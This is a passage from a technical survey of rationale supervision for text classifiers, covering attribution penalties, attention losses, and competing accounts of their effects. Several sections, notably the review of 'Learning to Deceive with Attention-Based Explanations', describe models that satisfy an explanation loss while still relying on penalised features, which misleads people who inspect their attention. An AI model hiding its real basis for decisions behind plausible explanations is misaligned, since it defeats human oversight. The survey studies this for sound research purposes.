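The average can capture a word's effect even where the gradient at the input is close to zero. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the total change in the output. In practice, an average over a finite number of steps, here 50, replaces the integral.

The penalty was $\sum_{i \in I}(a_i - k)^2$, where $I$ contains the tokens on a hand-written list and $k$ is the target score. Liu and Avci set $k$ to 0 for identity terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". They trained a convolutional network, which detects short word sequences, on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. With the penalty, the network gave the two example sentences probabilities of 14.1% and 14.4%. On sentences built from templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate [identity]", the AUC for detecting toxicity rose from 0.885 to 0.952. The sum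 of the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 2.77 to 0.01.

Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder removed those gaps completely, but it lowered the F1 score on real comments from 0.728 to 0.607. With the penalty, the score was 0.752. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier also disregards an identity term when someone uses it as an insult.

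Rieger and colleagues avoided second derivatives by penalising contextual decomposition scores. Contextual decomposition splits the vectors in each layer into one part that comes from a chosen group of tokens and another that comes from everything else. It carries both parts through the network to the output, where the first part becomes the group's score. Since this calculation runs forwards only, training on the penalty needs only ordinary backpropagation. The method can also score a group of words together, so a penalty can target an interaction between words.

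For their text experiments, they planted shortcuts in SST and trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a target score of zero for the planted words. The test data did not contain the shortcuts:

| Planted shortcut | Share of training sentences affected | Test accuracy without penalty | Test accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative ones | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
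| "a" in positive reviews, "the" in negative ones | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" in positive reviews, "he" in negative ones | 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test sentences that contain one of the pronouns. The gains are large, but this is a favourable case because the researchers knew exactly which words were misleading.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, took up a shortcut that arises naturally. Hateful posts often name a group, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. They selected 25 group identifiers from the most heavily weighted words in a simple linear classifier and penalised their occlusion scores in BERT. An occlusion score is the change in the model's output when padding replaces a word, so computing it takes extra forward passes and no input gradient. Their main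 version, sampling and occlusion, also replaces the neighbouring words with samples from a language model and averages the result:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\right], \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_{w \in x \cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

Here $s$ is the difference between the model's scores for "hate" and "non-hate", $x \setminus w$ is the text with $w$ masked, and $S$ is the list of identifiers. Because of the averaging, $\phi$ estimates what the word contributes regardless of its neighbours. A target of zero therefore still allows the model to use "black" in combination with particular surrounding words.

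Kennedy and colleagues trained the models on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab. To count false alarms, they also ran the models on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the identifiers, assuming that none of the articles were hateful.

| Training on Gab posts | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| BERT with identifiers removed from the text | 63.4 | 89.8% |
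| BERT with penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| BERT with penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty prevented about as many false alarms as removing the words, and it reduced the detection of hate by less. The differences in F1 between the penalised models and plain BERT are small compared with the spread across ten runs, which was 3.1 points for plain BERT. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the penalty made little difference to F1, but it raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to as much as 95.4%. Models trained on one site and tested on the other gave mixed results. With $\alpha = 1$, F1 rose from 53.8 to 56.8 when the test site was Gab and fell from 42.8 to 39.2 when it was Stormfront.

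### Penalties that pull towards relevant words

Ghaeini and colleagues wanted marked words to count in favour of the label. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\; -Z_i\sum_{j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 for a marked word and $j$ runs over the numbers in its vector. If the gradients for a marked word add up to −0.3, the penalty is 0.3. Once the sum is positive, however slightly, the penalty is zero. Unmarked words never enter the loss, so this version pulls towards some words without pushing away from the others. It is also a weak demand, because it controls only the sign of the score.

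They had no human rationales, so they simulated them from existing datasets. In one task, the model decides whether a sentence mentions an event, and the marked words are those annotators had already labelled as naming the event. In the other, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a fill-in-the-blank question, and the marked word is the answer. The penalty applied to the word vectors and two later layers of a convolutional network.

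Accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. On the event dataset ACE, the share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from 61.6% to 99.3% at the word vectors, but only from 63.3% to 65.5% at the last of the three penalised layers. Ghaeini and colleagues also deleted the marked words from the positive examples. On ACE, the proportion of these examples that the model detected fell by 40.9% with the penalty and 32.6% without it. On the other three datasets, the two falls differed by only 1.4 to 3.7 points.

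Liu and Avci also used their loss in this direction, setting the target $k$ to 1 for a list of toxic words. This target is hard to meet because the attributions in a text add up to the change in a probability, which can't exceed 1. Two toxic words can therefore both score 1 only if the other tokens have a negative total. With 1% of the training data, the five toxic words they report had average scores of only 0.035 to 0.142, compared with slightly below zero without the penalty.

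The penalty clearly improved accuracy with 1% or 5% of the data and helped less as the data grew. But when data were scarcest, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than both classifiers. Much of the benefit in that setting may have come from the word list.

### Attribution penalties in 2025 and 2026

Of these early text experiments, only Kennedy and colleagues' used a pretrained language model, but more recent papers apply the same ideas to such models. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) continues the work on misleading words by penalising the mean squared attribution of tokens flagged as spurious, with a weight of 0.1. An optional second loss brings the final CLS vector of a text closer to that of an altered version. On the hardest transfers between domains, the attribution penalty worked best without the second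 loss.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) instead trains a model so that its integrated gradients match a full set of external word scores. It normalises both sets of scores, then penalises the squared error between them.

*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) trains RoBERTa on HateXplain with a penalty on the squared error between each token's attribution and the human annotators' mark for that token. Macro F1 was 0.82 without the penalty, 0.82 when attributions were computed with input times gradient, and 0.83 with integrated gradients. With an attention loss, it was 0.84.

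That method rescales the attributions in each text so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The loss can then change which tokens score higher than others, but it cannot control how strongly any of them affects the output. Liu and Avci instead set a target of zero for an unscaled attribution, which penalised the size of the effect directly.

Researchers also have to decide how to turn each token's vector of attributions into a single score. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) computes integrated gradients in 50 steps and uses the length of each token's vector as its score. It then sets negative scores to zero, to keep words that count against the predicted class from appearing as evidence for it. As described, this step has no effect because a length is never negative, so a word that counts against the class can score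 as highly as one that supports it. Summing the vector's entries, as Liu and Avci do, keeps the sign.

### What the penalties cost

Joshi and colleagues chose input times gradient to represent gradient methods because it takes only one backward pass to compute. Training then needs another backward pass through that calculation. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 gradients for each text, and training has to differentiate through all of them. The table shows how much longer training took with a penalty than without one.

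| Source | Network | Attribution in the loss | Training time as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Avci | Convolutional, text | Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 30 |
| Liu and Avci | Convolutional, text | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 6 |
| Rieger and colleagues | Convolutional, images | Squared input gradient | 2.4 |
| Rieger and colleagues | Convolutional, images | Contextual decomposition | 3.6 |
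| Kennedy and colleagues | BERT | Occlusion | 2.5 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | BERT | Sampling and occlusion | 3.9 |
| *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* | RoBERTa | Input times gradient | 1.7 |
| *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* | RoBERTa | Integrated gradients | 6.2 |

Slowdown multiples from different papers are only roughly comparable, since they depend on the network and the code. The RoBERTa experiments also recorded a multiple of 1.7 for the attention loss. Attention weights need no extra backward pass, so part of that slowdown probably comes from the implementation. Within each paper, though, more passes clearly lengthen training. Liu and Avci cut training from 30 minutes to 6 by taking 10 steps instead of 50.

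Memory can matter as much as time. The sampling and occlusion method raised BERT's memory use by only 7%, from 9,095 to 9,725 megabytes. Rieger and colleagues say contextual decomposition is often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient methods, but in their measurements on digit images it was slower than the squared gradient penalty and used about 50% more memory. They expect the advantage to appear when researchers freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last few. Contextual decomposition then needs no gradients for the frozen layers, but an input gradient must still pass through all of them.

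## Three accounts of what the training does

Attention losses and attribution penalties act directly on a model's explanation, but researchers disagree about how they affect the decision being explained. On the reliance account, the model comes to depend more on the words people marked and therefore generalises better. On the display account, the explanation changes while the basis of the decision stays mostly the same. On the regularisation account, the extra loss helps by constraining or disturbing training, and which words the loss favours hardly matters.

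### The reliance account

Stacey and colleagues, in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, and Joshi and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Labels leave open which features a classifier should use. Many rules fit the same training labels, and some of them are shortcuts.
2. A human rationale names some features as the reasons for the label. A loss that rewards agreement with the rationale therefore favours rules that use those features.
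3. People's reasons come from what the label means, not from how someone collected the data.
4. A model that uses the same features will therefore do better on data from other sources.

In one e-SNLI example, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". Suppose that nearly every training hypothesis about sleeping contradicts its premise. A model could then answer "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appears and ignore the premise. Its answer here would match the label, so the label alone would not correct this shortcut. But the annotator's explanation, that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims, also contains "swims", which occurs only in the premise. A model that relied on both words would have to compare the two sentences.

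Most earlier attempts to make inference models more robust taught them what to avoid. Researchers would, for instance, train a weak model to exploit a known bias and then push the main model away from it. Stacey and colleagues point out that such methods usually reduce accuracy on familiar data. They expected to avoid this loss by teaching the model what to use instead.

Joshi and colleagues call the human rationale an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions over others that the labels alone don't supply. They extend the argument to lists of sentiment words, which describe the task rather than a particular dataset and so may carry over to new data even better than marks on individual film review snippets.

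On this account, the loss increases reliance on the marked words, and this increase improves generalisation. Either claim could be true without the other. The first depends on an assumption not stated in the argument above, that a model can't satisfy the loss without relying more on those words.

### The display account

Ferreira and colleagues reject that assumption. Their case has four steps:

1. The loss depends on the output of one attribution method, which is only a proxy for the model's decision process.
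2. A flexible network can change the proxy and still base its predictions on the same features as before.
3. Training also rewards correct labels, and researchers usually choose the final settings by classification performance. There is little pressure to give up an unmarked feature that helps with the labels.
4. A closer match between the trained attribution and the human rationales is therefore no evidence that the model relies more on the marked words.

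They call this "hacking" the loss, a term from reinforcement learning, where a system can earn a high reward without doing the intended task. They still expect the trained attribution to change if reliance increases. But they argue that this change alone doesn't prove that reliance has increased, so researchers also need to examine the model with attribution methods that weren't used in training.

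How easily a network can do this depends on the attribution method. Top-layer attention is a local method, since it describes a single layer. As in the question-mark example, it can highlight exactly the marked words while the vectors at those words carry information from unmarked ones. Attention rollout and input times gradient are global methods, which cover all or most of the network, so a loss on them leaves less room for computation it doesn't affect. The display account is therefore most convincing for a loss on the attention of one layer.

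This account doesn't explain why supervised models sometimes do better on unfamiliar data. If the features behind the decision haven't changed, the improvement must have another cause.

### The regularisation account

Herrewijnen and colleagues offer such a cause for most of their results:

1. A large pretrained network can fit a small training set very closely, including details that don't recur in other texts.
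2. An attention loss gives the network a second target, which interferes with fitting the labels and so slows overfitting.
3. This interference doesn't depend on which words the target names, so random words should help about as much as human rationales.

To support the idea that interference can help, they cite Christopher Bishop's 1995 result that training with noise is equivalent to a standard form of regularisation. The parallel is loose because Bishop's result concerns small random changes to the inputs, whereas an attention loss leaves the inputs unchanged and adds a term to the objective.

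Training a model on randomly shuffled labels can test whether an attention loss hinders memorisation. The texts no longer predict the labels, so the model can fit the training data only by memorising it. If the attention loss slows this fitting, it must be hindering memorisation.

The broadest form of this account, that any constraint on attention is enough to help, is probably too strong. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves found little benefit from a loss that spreads attention evenly over all tokens. Stacey and colleagues shuffled their attention targets within each sentence to rule out regularisation, and the resulting model did worse than one without supervision.

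The display and regularisation accounts can both be true. A model could satisfy the attention loss without changing which words it relies on, and the extra loss could still reduce overfitting.

### How each account can be right somewhere

None of the accounts has to hold for every model. Ferreira and colleagues found the display pattern when they trained top-layer attention in the usual way. When they instead pushed the loss on a global method close to its minimum, independent attributions shifted towards the human rationales, which fits the first claim of the reliance account. But classification on unfamiliar data got worse, which contradicts the second claim.

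The effect of the training also depends on the data. On ordinary datasets, Herrewijnen and colleagues often got similar improvements from human rationales and random tokens, but human rationales did better against strong shortcuts planted in the training data. Perhaps a pretrained model already uses sensible words for an ordinary sentiment task, so the rationales have little to correct and their only remaining effect is to disturb training. With a strong shortcut, the rationales contain information that the labels don't.

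The choice of model may also matter. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, applied attention supervision to four models of similar size, two encoders and two decoders, on six datasets. BERT benefited when the test topics differed from the training topics, but the effects were inconsistent across tasks and models. This inconsistency fits the idea that the training does different things in different settings, but it could also mean that the effects are small and noisy.

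### What each account predicts

The table compares a model trained on human rationales with an unsupervised model, except where it mentions random tokens.

| Observation | Reliance account | Display account | Regularisation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attribution | Agrees more with human rationales | Agrees more with human rationales | Agrees more with whichever tokens the target names |
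| Independent attributions | Also agree more with human rationales | Change little | No particular shift towards human rationales |
| Erasure test on the human-marked words | Deleting them changes the prediction more | Deleting them changes the prediction about as much as before | Similar effect after training on human or random tokens |
| Out-of-distribution tests and planted shortcuts | Better results, because the model relies on the marked words instead of shortcuts | No gain from changed reliance, and the shortcut keeps its influence | Possible gains from less overfitting, similar with human and random tokens |
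| Random-token control | Clearly worse than human rationales | No firm prediction | About as good as human rationales |

The trained attribution can't show which of the three accounts is right, because all three predict that it will move towards the human rationales it is trained to match. It can only show whether the loss produced that change.

Independent attributions are more informative, but a lack of change in them is hard to interpret, because the model's reliance may have stayed the same or the method may have missed a small change. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise both possibilities for their own SHAP results. A clear shift in several independent methods would be stronger evidence for increased reliance than no shift would be against it.

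Erasure tests measure different things depending on how the deleted words are chosen. Deleting the human-marked words from both models' inputs compares how much each model depends on them. Many papers instead use the words that each model's own explanation ranks highest, to test whether the explanation is faithful. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when those words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. If the display account is right, supervision could lower comprehensiveness, because attention would now highlight words that the decision doesn't depend on. Eilertsen and colleagues, however, claim that for hate speech, supervised attention is more faithful as well as more plausible.

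Sufficiency has a further problem, even when people choose the rationale. Kamp and colleagues point out that keeping only the rationale removes the grammar that connected its words, and that the score also depends on what the missing context contributed. In one of their examples, a sentiment model is more confident of the right label when given "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence, because the rest of the sentence pushed the prediction toward the wrong label. A good sufficiency score therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the context.

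Planted shortcuts provide the clearest test of the reliance account, because researchers know which feature the model should stop using. If they reverse the shortcut in the test data, a model that still depends on it will get the answers wrong. Better results on this test are evidence that the model relies less on the shortcut, but researchers still need the random-token control to find out whether the human marks caused the improvement.

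The display account does not clearly imply a result for that control because it is about how training changes the explanation. A network that can match human marks without changing its decisions can presumably match random ones too. If the models trained on human and random marks perform similarly, that would fit both this account and the regularisation account, unless both models also outperform the unsupervised one.

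### Why accuracy alone cannot choose between them

On familiar data, a model that uses a shortcut can be as accurate as one that uses real reasons. Joshi and colleagues also note that models trained with different explanation losses score so similarly on familiar data that they are hard to tell apart. The differences are clearer on unfamiliar data, but a gain there could come from more reliance on the right words or from less overfitting. Accuracy can also fall when a model relies more on the marked words, as it did when Ferreira and colleagues strictly enforced the training.

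Research on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images, provides a warning. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model's gradients to highlight the image regions people consider relevant. The test set, VQA-CPv2, has a different distribution of answers for each type of question than the training set, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. Both methods had raised accuracy considerably, and researchers had credited this to better use of the images. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the relevance scores reversed or replaced by random numbers:

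| Relevance scores used in training | Test accuracy with HINT | Test accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Based on human annotations | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed, so that irrelevant regions score highest | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The accuracies are nearly identical whichever regions the loss favoured. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker fitting of the training data, since HINT with human scores reduced training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. They then dropped the relevance scores and added a loss that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. This loss gave a test accuracy of 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the data.

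The human scores did have some effect on the explanations. In models trained with them, the region with the largest gradient was among the three most relevant regions more often than in the control models, though still for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. But both methods train these same gradients, so the result describes the trained attribution and is only weak evidence of what the models rely on.

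This is strong evidence against using test accuracy to infer what a model relies on. It is weaker evidence about text classifiers, because almost anything that stops a model from guessing answers from the question raises accuracy on VQA-CPv2. On VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same between training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

Shrestha and colleagues recommend also reporting training accuracy, since they expect a model that really uses the right regions to improve on both the training and the test data. This check is useful but not decisive, because a model that stops using a shortcut can get wrong the training examples it had answered with that shortcut. Training accuracy can therefore fall even when the method has changed what the model relies on as intended.

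## Whether an attention loss constrains what the model computes

Accuracy can't show which words a model relies on, but the structure of the network shows what an attention loss forces it to change. In one head of BERT's top layer, the CLS position receives

$$o = \sum_{j} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention from CLS to position $j$, $h_j$ is the contextualised representation there and $W_V$ is the head's value matrix. The attention loss acts on $\alpha_j$, which multiplies a vector that may contain information from any word in the text.

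### When attention makes no difference

Suppose the lower layers have already summarised the sentence and written the same summary vector $s$ into every position. Every value vector is then $v = W_V s$, and

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v = v\sum_j \alpha_j = v$$

The last step uses only the fact that attention weights sum to 1, so every attention map gives the same output, whether it matches the human rationale perfectly or avoids it completely. In the question-mark example, the summary could be "ends in a question mark". Moving all the attention to "hate" would then leave the output unchanged, and the prediction would still flip when the punctuation changed.

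However, the head also computes its attention weights from the vectors $h_j$. If these were completely identical, their keys would be identical, the softmax would give every token the same weight, and the head could not match the rationale. So each vector needs two parts, a shared summary that the value matrix extracts and a word-specific part that the key matrix extracts. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and each head's keys and values have 64, which leaves plenty of room for both. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) includes a similar requirement in its definition, which counts alternative attention weights only if the head can produce them.

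The gradient shows how firmly the classification loss holds attention in place. Let $z_i$ be the score of token $i$ before the softmax, and $g$ the gradient of the classification loss with respect to $o$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial z_i} = \alpha_i\, g\cdot(v_i - o)$$

When all the value vectors are equal, this is zero for every token, so nothing opposes the attention loss in moving the weights. The opposition is also weak when the vectors differ only in ways that don't matter for the label.

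### How close real networks come

In a long text, different attention weights can produce the same output even when the value vectors differ. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, some changes to the attention weights leave the head's output unchanged. For a head with 64 dimensions, a text of $n$ tokens has at least $n - 65$ independent changes of this kind, because keeping the output fixed imposes 64 constraints and requiring the weights to sum to 1 adds another. A film review of 489 tokens therefore has at least 424, but the theorem guarantees none for a hate speech post of 27 tokens.

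Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change of this kind always gives another valid attention map. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such changes can make the map match the human rationale, or that the head's queries and keys could produce the changed map.

Brunner and colleagues also define effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cancels out. In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts got longer. Effective attention weights can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative whose weights remain a probability distribution.

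The token vectors in a recurrent network can be fairly close to identical. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured the average cosine similarity between each token's vector and the mean vector of the text, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs and from 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. On several datasets, shuffling the attention weights barely changed the output.

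Mohankumar and colleagues then penalised this similarity during training. On SST, similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.20 and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%. Across their datasets, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more than it did without the penalty. Such a penalty might also make an attention loss more effective, but they did not train on human rationales.

BERT is further from the extreme case. Brunner and colleagues found that each of its vectors largely keeps the identity of its own word, which usually remains the largest single contributor to the vector even in late layers. Most of the context in a vector comes from nearby words. But a shortcut can work without a full summary at every position, as long as the marked words' vectors carry one extra piece of information, such as the final punctuation mark.

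### Other ways around the loss

Even without shared information, a network can compensate for a change in attention by rescaling its value vectors, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. Only the product $\alpha_j v_j$ enters the sum. If the attention to the question mark falls from 0.05 to 0.005, a value vector ten times as long makes the same contribution. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so a suitable factor always exists, but it may be impractically large, and the network has to find the right one for each text.

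The model can also get around the loss through unsupervised heads, such as the nine that Stacey and colleagues left in the top layer. A loss on the average of all 12 heads also leaves individual heads some freedom. The softmax target for "I hate this movie" puts 0.175 on "movie", and the average would be about the same if two heads gave "movie" all their attention and the other ten ignored it.

The residual connection carries information from lower layers forward in the CLS representation, so not all of it has to come through top-layer attention. If CLS gets information about the question mark in the fifth layer, its representation can still contain that information in the twelfth, even if its top-layer attention to the question mark is almost zero.

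Lower layers can also move the information to a word that the loss favours. Supervising the attention from CLS in every layer would not prevent this, because information from the question mark reaches "hate" through the attention between those two positions, which such a loss doesn't constrain. A loss on attention rollout restricts these indirect paths more.

An attention loss constrains a model much more if the model attends directly to plain word embeddings, because each vector in the weighted average represents only one word. If the weight on the question mark is zero, the question mark is left out of the computation. Rescaling can still offset a small weight, but not a weight of zero.

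### The debate over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer and no human rationales. The experiments are still relevant to attention losses because they tested how much a model's output depends on its attention weights.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention with input gradients using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For negative IMDB film reviews, the average tau was 0.37 with a recurrent encoder and 0.65 with a simple encoder that processed each word separately. For newsgroup posts about baseball, the figures were 0.08 and 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the low agreement, because its vector for one word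 can contain information about all the others.

"Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Another set of weights highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output was 0.01 both times, a confident negative. Such alternatives existed for many texts across the paper's datasets. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and changing the attention did change the prediction.

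Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks that attended to whole sentences, they compared zeroing the weight of the most attended sentence with zeroing that of a random one. On each of four datasets, neither change altered the decision for 84% to 90% of the texts. Redundancy explains some of these results, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. But in networks that attended to individual words, Serrano and Smith often had to zero a large share of the weights before the decision changed.

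Their comparison of encoders suggests another reason. As positions were removed, decisions changed much sooner when a word's vector could include only two neighbours on each side than with a recurrent encoder, and sooner still with no encoder. Accuracies on questions from Yahoo Answers were fairly similar, at 75.5%, 73.1% and 72.3%. The recurrent encoder seems to have spread the evidence over many positions, so removing a few lost little.

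Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text. This search doesn't show that any single model would produce all the alternative weights. They also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

Some of the datasets were also poor tests, because attention barely affected the models' scores. Giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score for news topics only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention did matter for diabetes, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

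Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. Their loss was

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model, $a$ is the new one, and TVD, the total variation distance, is half the summed absolute difference between their predicted probabilities. Training succeeded on all four of the datasets they kept. On IMDB reviews, one new model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention was substantially different. This is more relevant to rationale supervision than the weights that Jain and Wallace found, because here gradient descent changed a whole network's attention and left its predictions almost the same.

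The new attention maps still did worse than the original ones when Wiegreffe and Pinter used each as fixed weights in a simple classifier that processed each word separately. On IMDB reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though a recurrent network could predict just as well without them.

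*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) partly reconciles the two sides. It found that attention weights agree with other measures of importance when the weights are essential to the prediction, but not when attention is only a gate that scales each vector up or down.

### Penalising attention to words the model needs

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, ran the most direct test of whether a model can satisfy an attention loss and keep using the words it penalises. They chose tokens that the model needed for high accuracy and penalised attention to them:

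$$R = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of penalised tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 when these tokens receive half of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%. The attention mass loss used in rationale supervision acts on the same quantity, but for the unmarked tokens instead of the penalised ones.

They used four classification tasks:

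- **Occupation:** deciding whether a biography describes a surgeon or another physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, to encourage the models to use gender. The penalised tokens were words that indicate gender.
- **Gender:** labelling Wikipedia biographies as male or female. The labels came from the pronouns, which were also the penalised tokens.
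- **Sentiment:** classifying an SST sentence followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. They penalised the whole SST sentence, the only part with any bearing on the label.
- **Admission:** predicting from a reference letter whether a student got into graduate school. The penalised tokens gave the student's rank and percentile.

The table shows the first three tasks, with $\lambda = 1$. For BERT, the penalty and the attention figures are averages over heads.

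| Task | Model | Accuracy with the tokens removed or anonymised | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Attention to the tokens without penalty | Attention to the tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Word embeddings | 93.8% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 51.4% | 1.3% |
| Occupation | Recurrent | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 50.3% | under 0.01% |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 13.9% | under 0.001% |
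| Gender | Word embeddings | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender | Recurrent | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | under 0.000001% |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 80.8% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment | Word embeddings | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 8.7% |
| Sentiment | Recurrent | 49.1% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 77.7% | 0.07% |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 59.0% | under 0.001% |

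The result is clearest on the gender task, where no model got above 73% without the pronouns, so a penalised model that scores 99% or more must still be using them. On the sentiment task, the two smaller models lost much of their accuracy, and the embedding model fell to chance. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models had too few parameters to satisfy both losses. On the admission task, the penalised recurrent model scored 74.2%, no better than the 74.7% scored by one without the rank and percentile.

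Pruthi and colleagues traced how the smaller models got around the penalty. After training the models on the gender task, they set the attention to the pronouns to exactly zero. The recurrent model still got more than 99% right, so other positions must have carried the information. The embedding model fell to about 50%. During training, its vectors for the pronouns had grown considerably longer, which offset the small attention weights.

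The BERT result is more surprising because Pruthi and colleagues had blocked all attention between penalised tokens and other words, in both directions and in every layer, and had also stopped other tokens from attending to CLS. The pronouns therefore could not pass their information to neighbouring words. Pruthi and colleagues don't trace how BERT kept its accuracy, but longer vectors at the penalised tokens are one possible explanation.

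In another experiment, networks learned to reverse a sequence, so each output word had one known source. The penalty cut attention to the correct source from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy fell from 100% to 99.8%. Some networks attended one or two positions away from the correct word, and others put all their attention on the first position. These networks differed only in their random seed, so the loss and data don't determine how a network gets around the penalty.

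The resulting attention maps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at 50 occupation predictions from each of several recurrent models, with words highlighted by attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although the penalised model was just as accurate and still used gender. For how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, they gave the ordinary model 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised model 2.67. The study is very small, and gender may not have affected every prediction. Still, the study shows that an attention loss can hide a model's use of a feature from someone who inspects its attention.

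These experiments made workarounds more likely than rationale supervision usually does. The penalised tokens contained information missing from the rest of the text, so the classification loss strongly rewarded models for continuing to use them. Pruthi and colleagues also searched the models saved during training for one that kept its accuracy while reducing attention to these tokens as much as possible. Human rationales, by contrast, usually mark words that help predict the label, so a model can satisfy both losses by relying on those words.

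### Depth and the plausibility of attention

The mixing that makes attention weights matter less to the output can also make them harder to train. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) put a single attention layer on top of one, three or five recurrent layers. They compared human rationales with two alternatives that need less annotation: a penalty on spreading attention over many words and a target map based mainly on parts of speech. They used HateXplain, e-SNLI and a collection of restaurant reviews.

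With one recurrent layer, human rationales made attention more plausible on all three datasets but somewhat reduced classification performance on e-SNLI. Adding recurrent layers improved classification but made plausible attention harder to get with every method. Overall, the number of layers affected plausibility more than the choice of method did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that deeper networks keep the information needed to predict the label and lose information that would let the attention layer tell words apart. This matches the complication in the proof, where a head can't single out the marked words if their vectors are the same as all the others.

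Nguyen and colleagues therefore doubt that attention in deep transformers such as BERT can be plausible. Their preliminary experiments on such models were discouraging, but Stacey and colleagues had more success. When they used top-layer attention to predict which words annotators had highlighted in the premise, supervision raised the F1 score from almost zero to 57 out of 100. BERT's residual connections may explain the difference, because they help each position keep the identity of its word. BERT's vectors could then be distinct enough to match the human marks and mixed enough to carry other information, as the workaround requires.

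### Whether training finds these solutions

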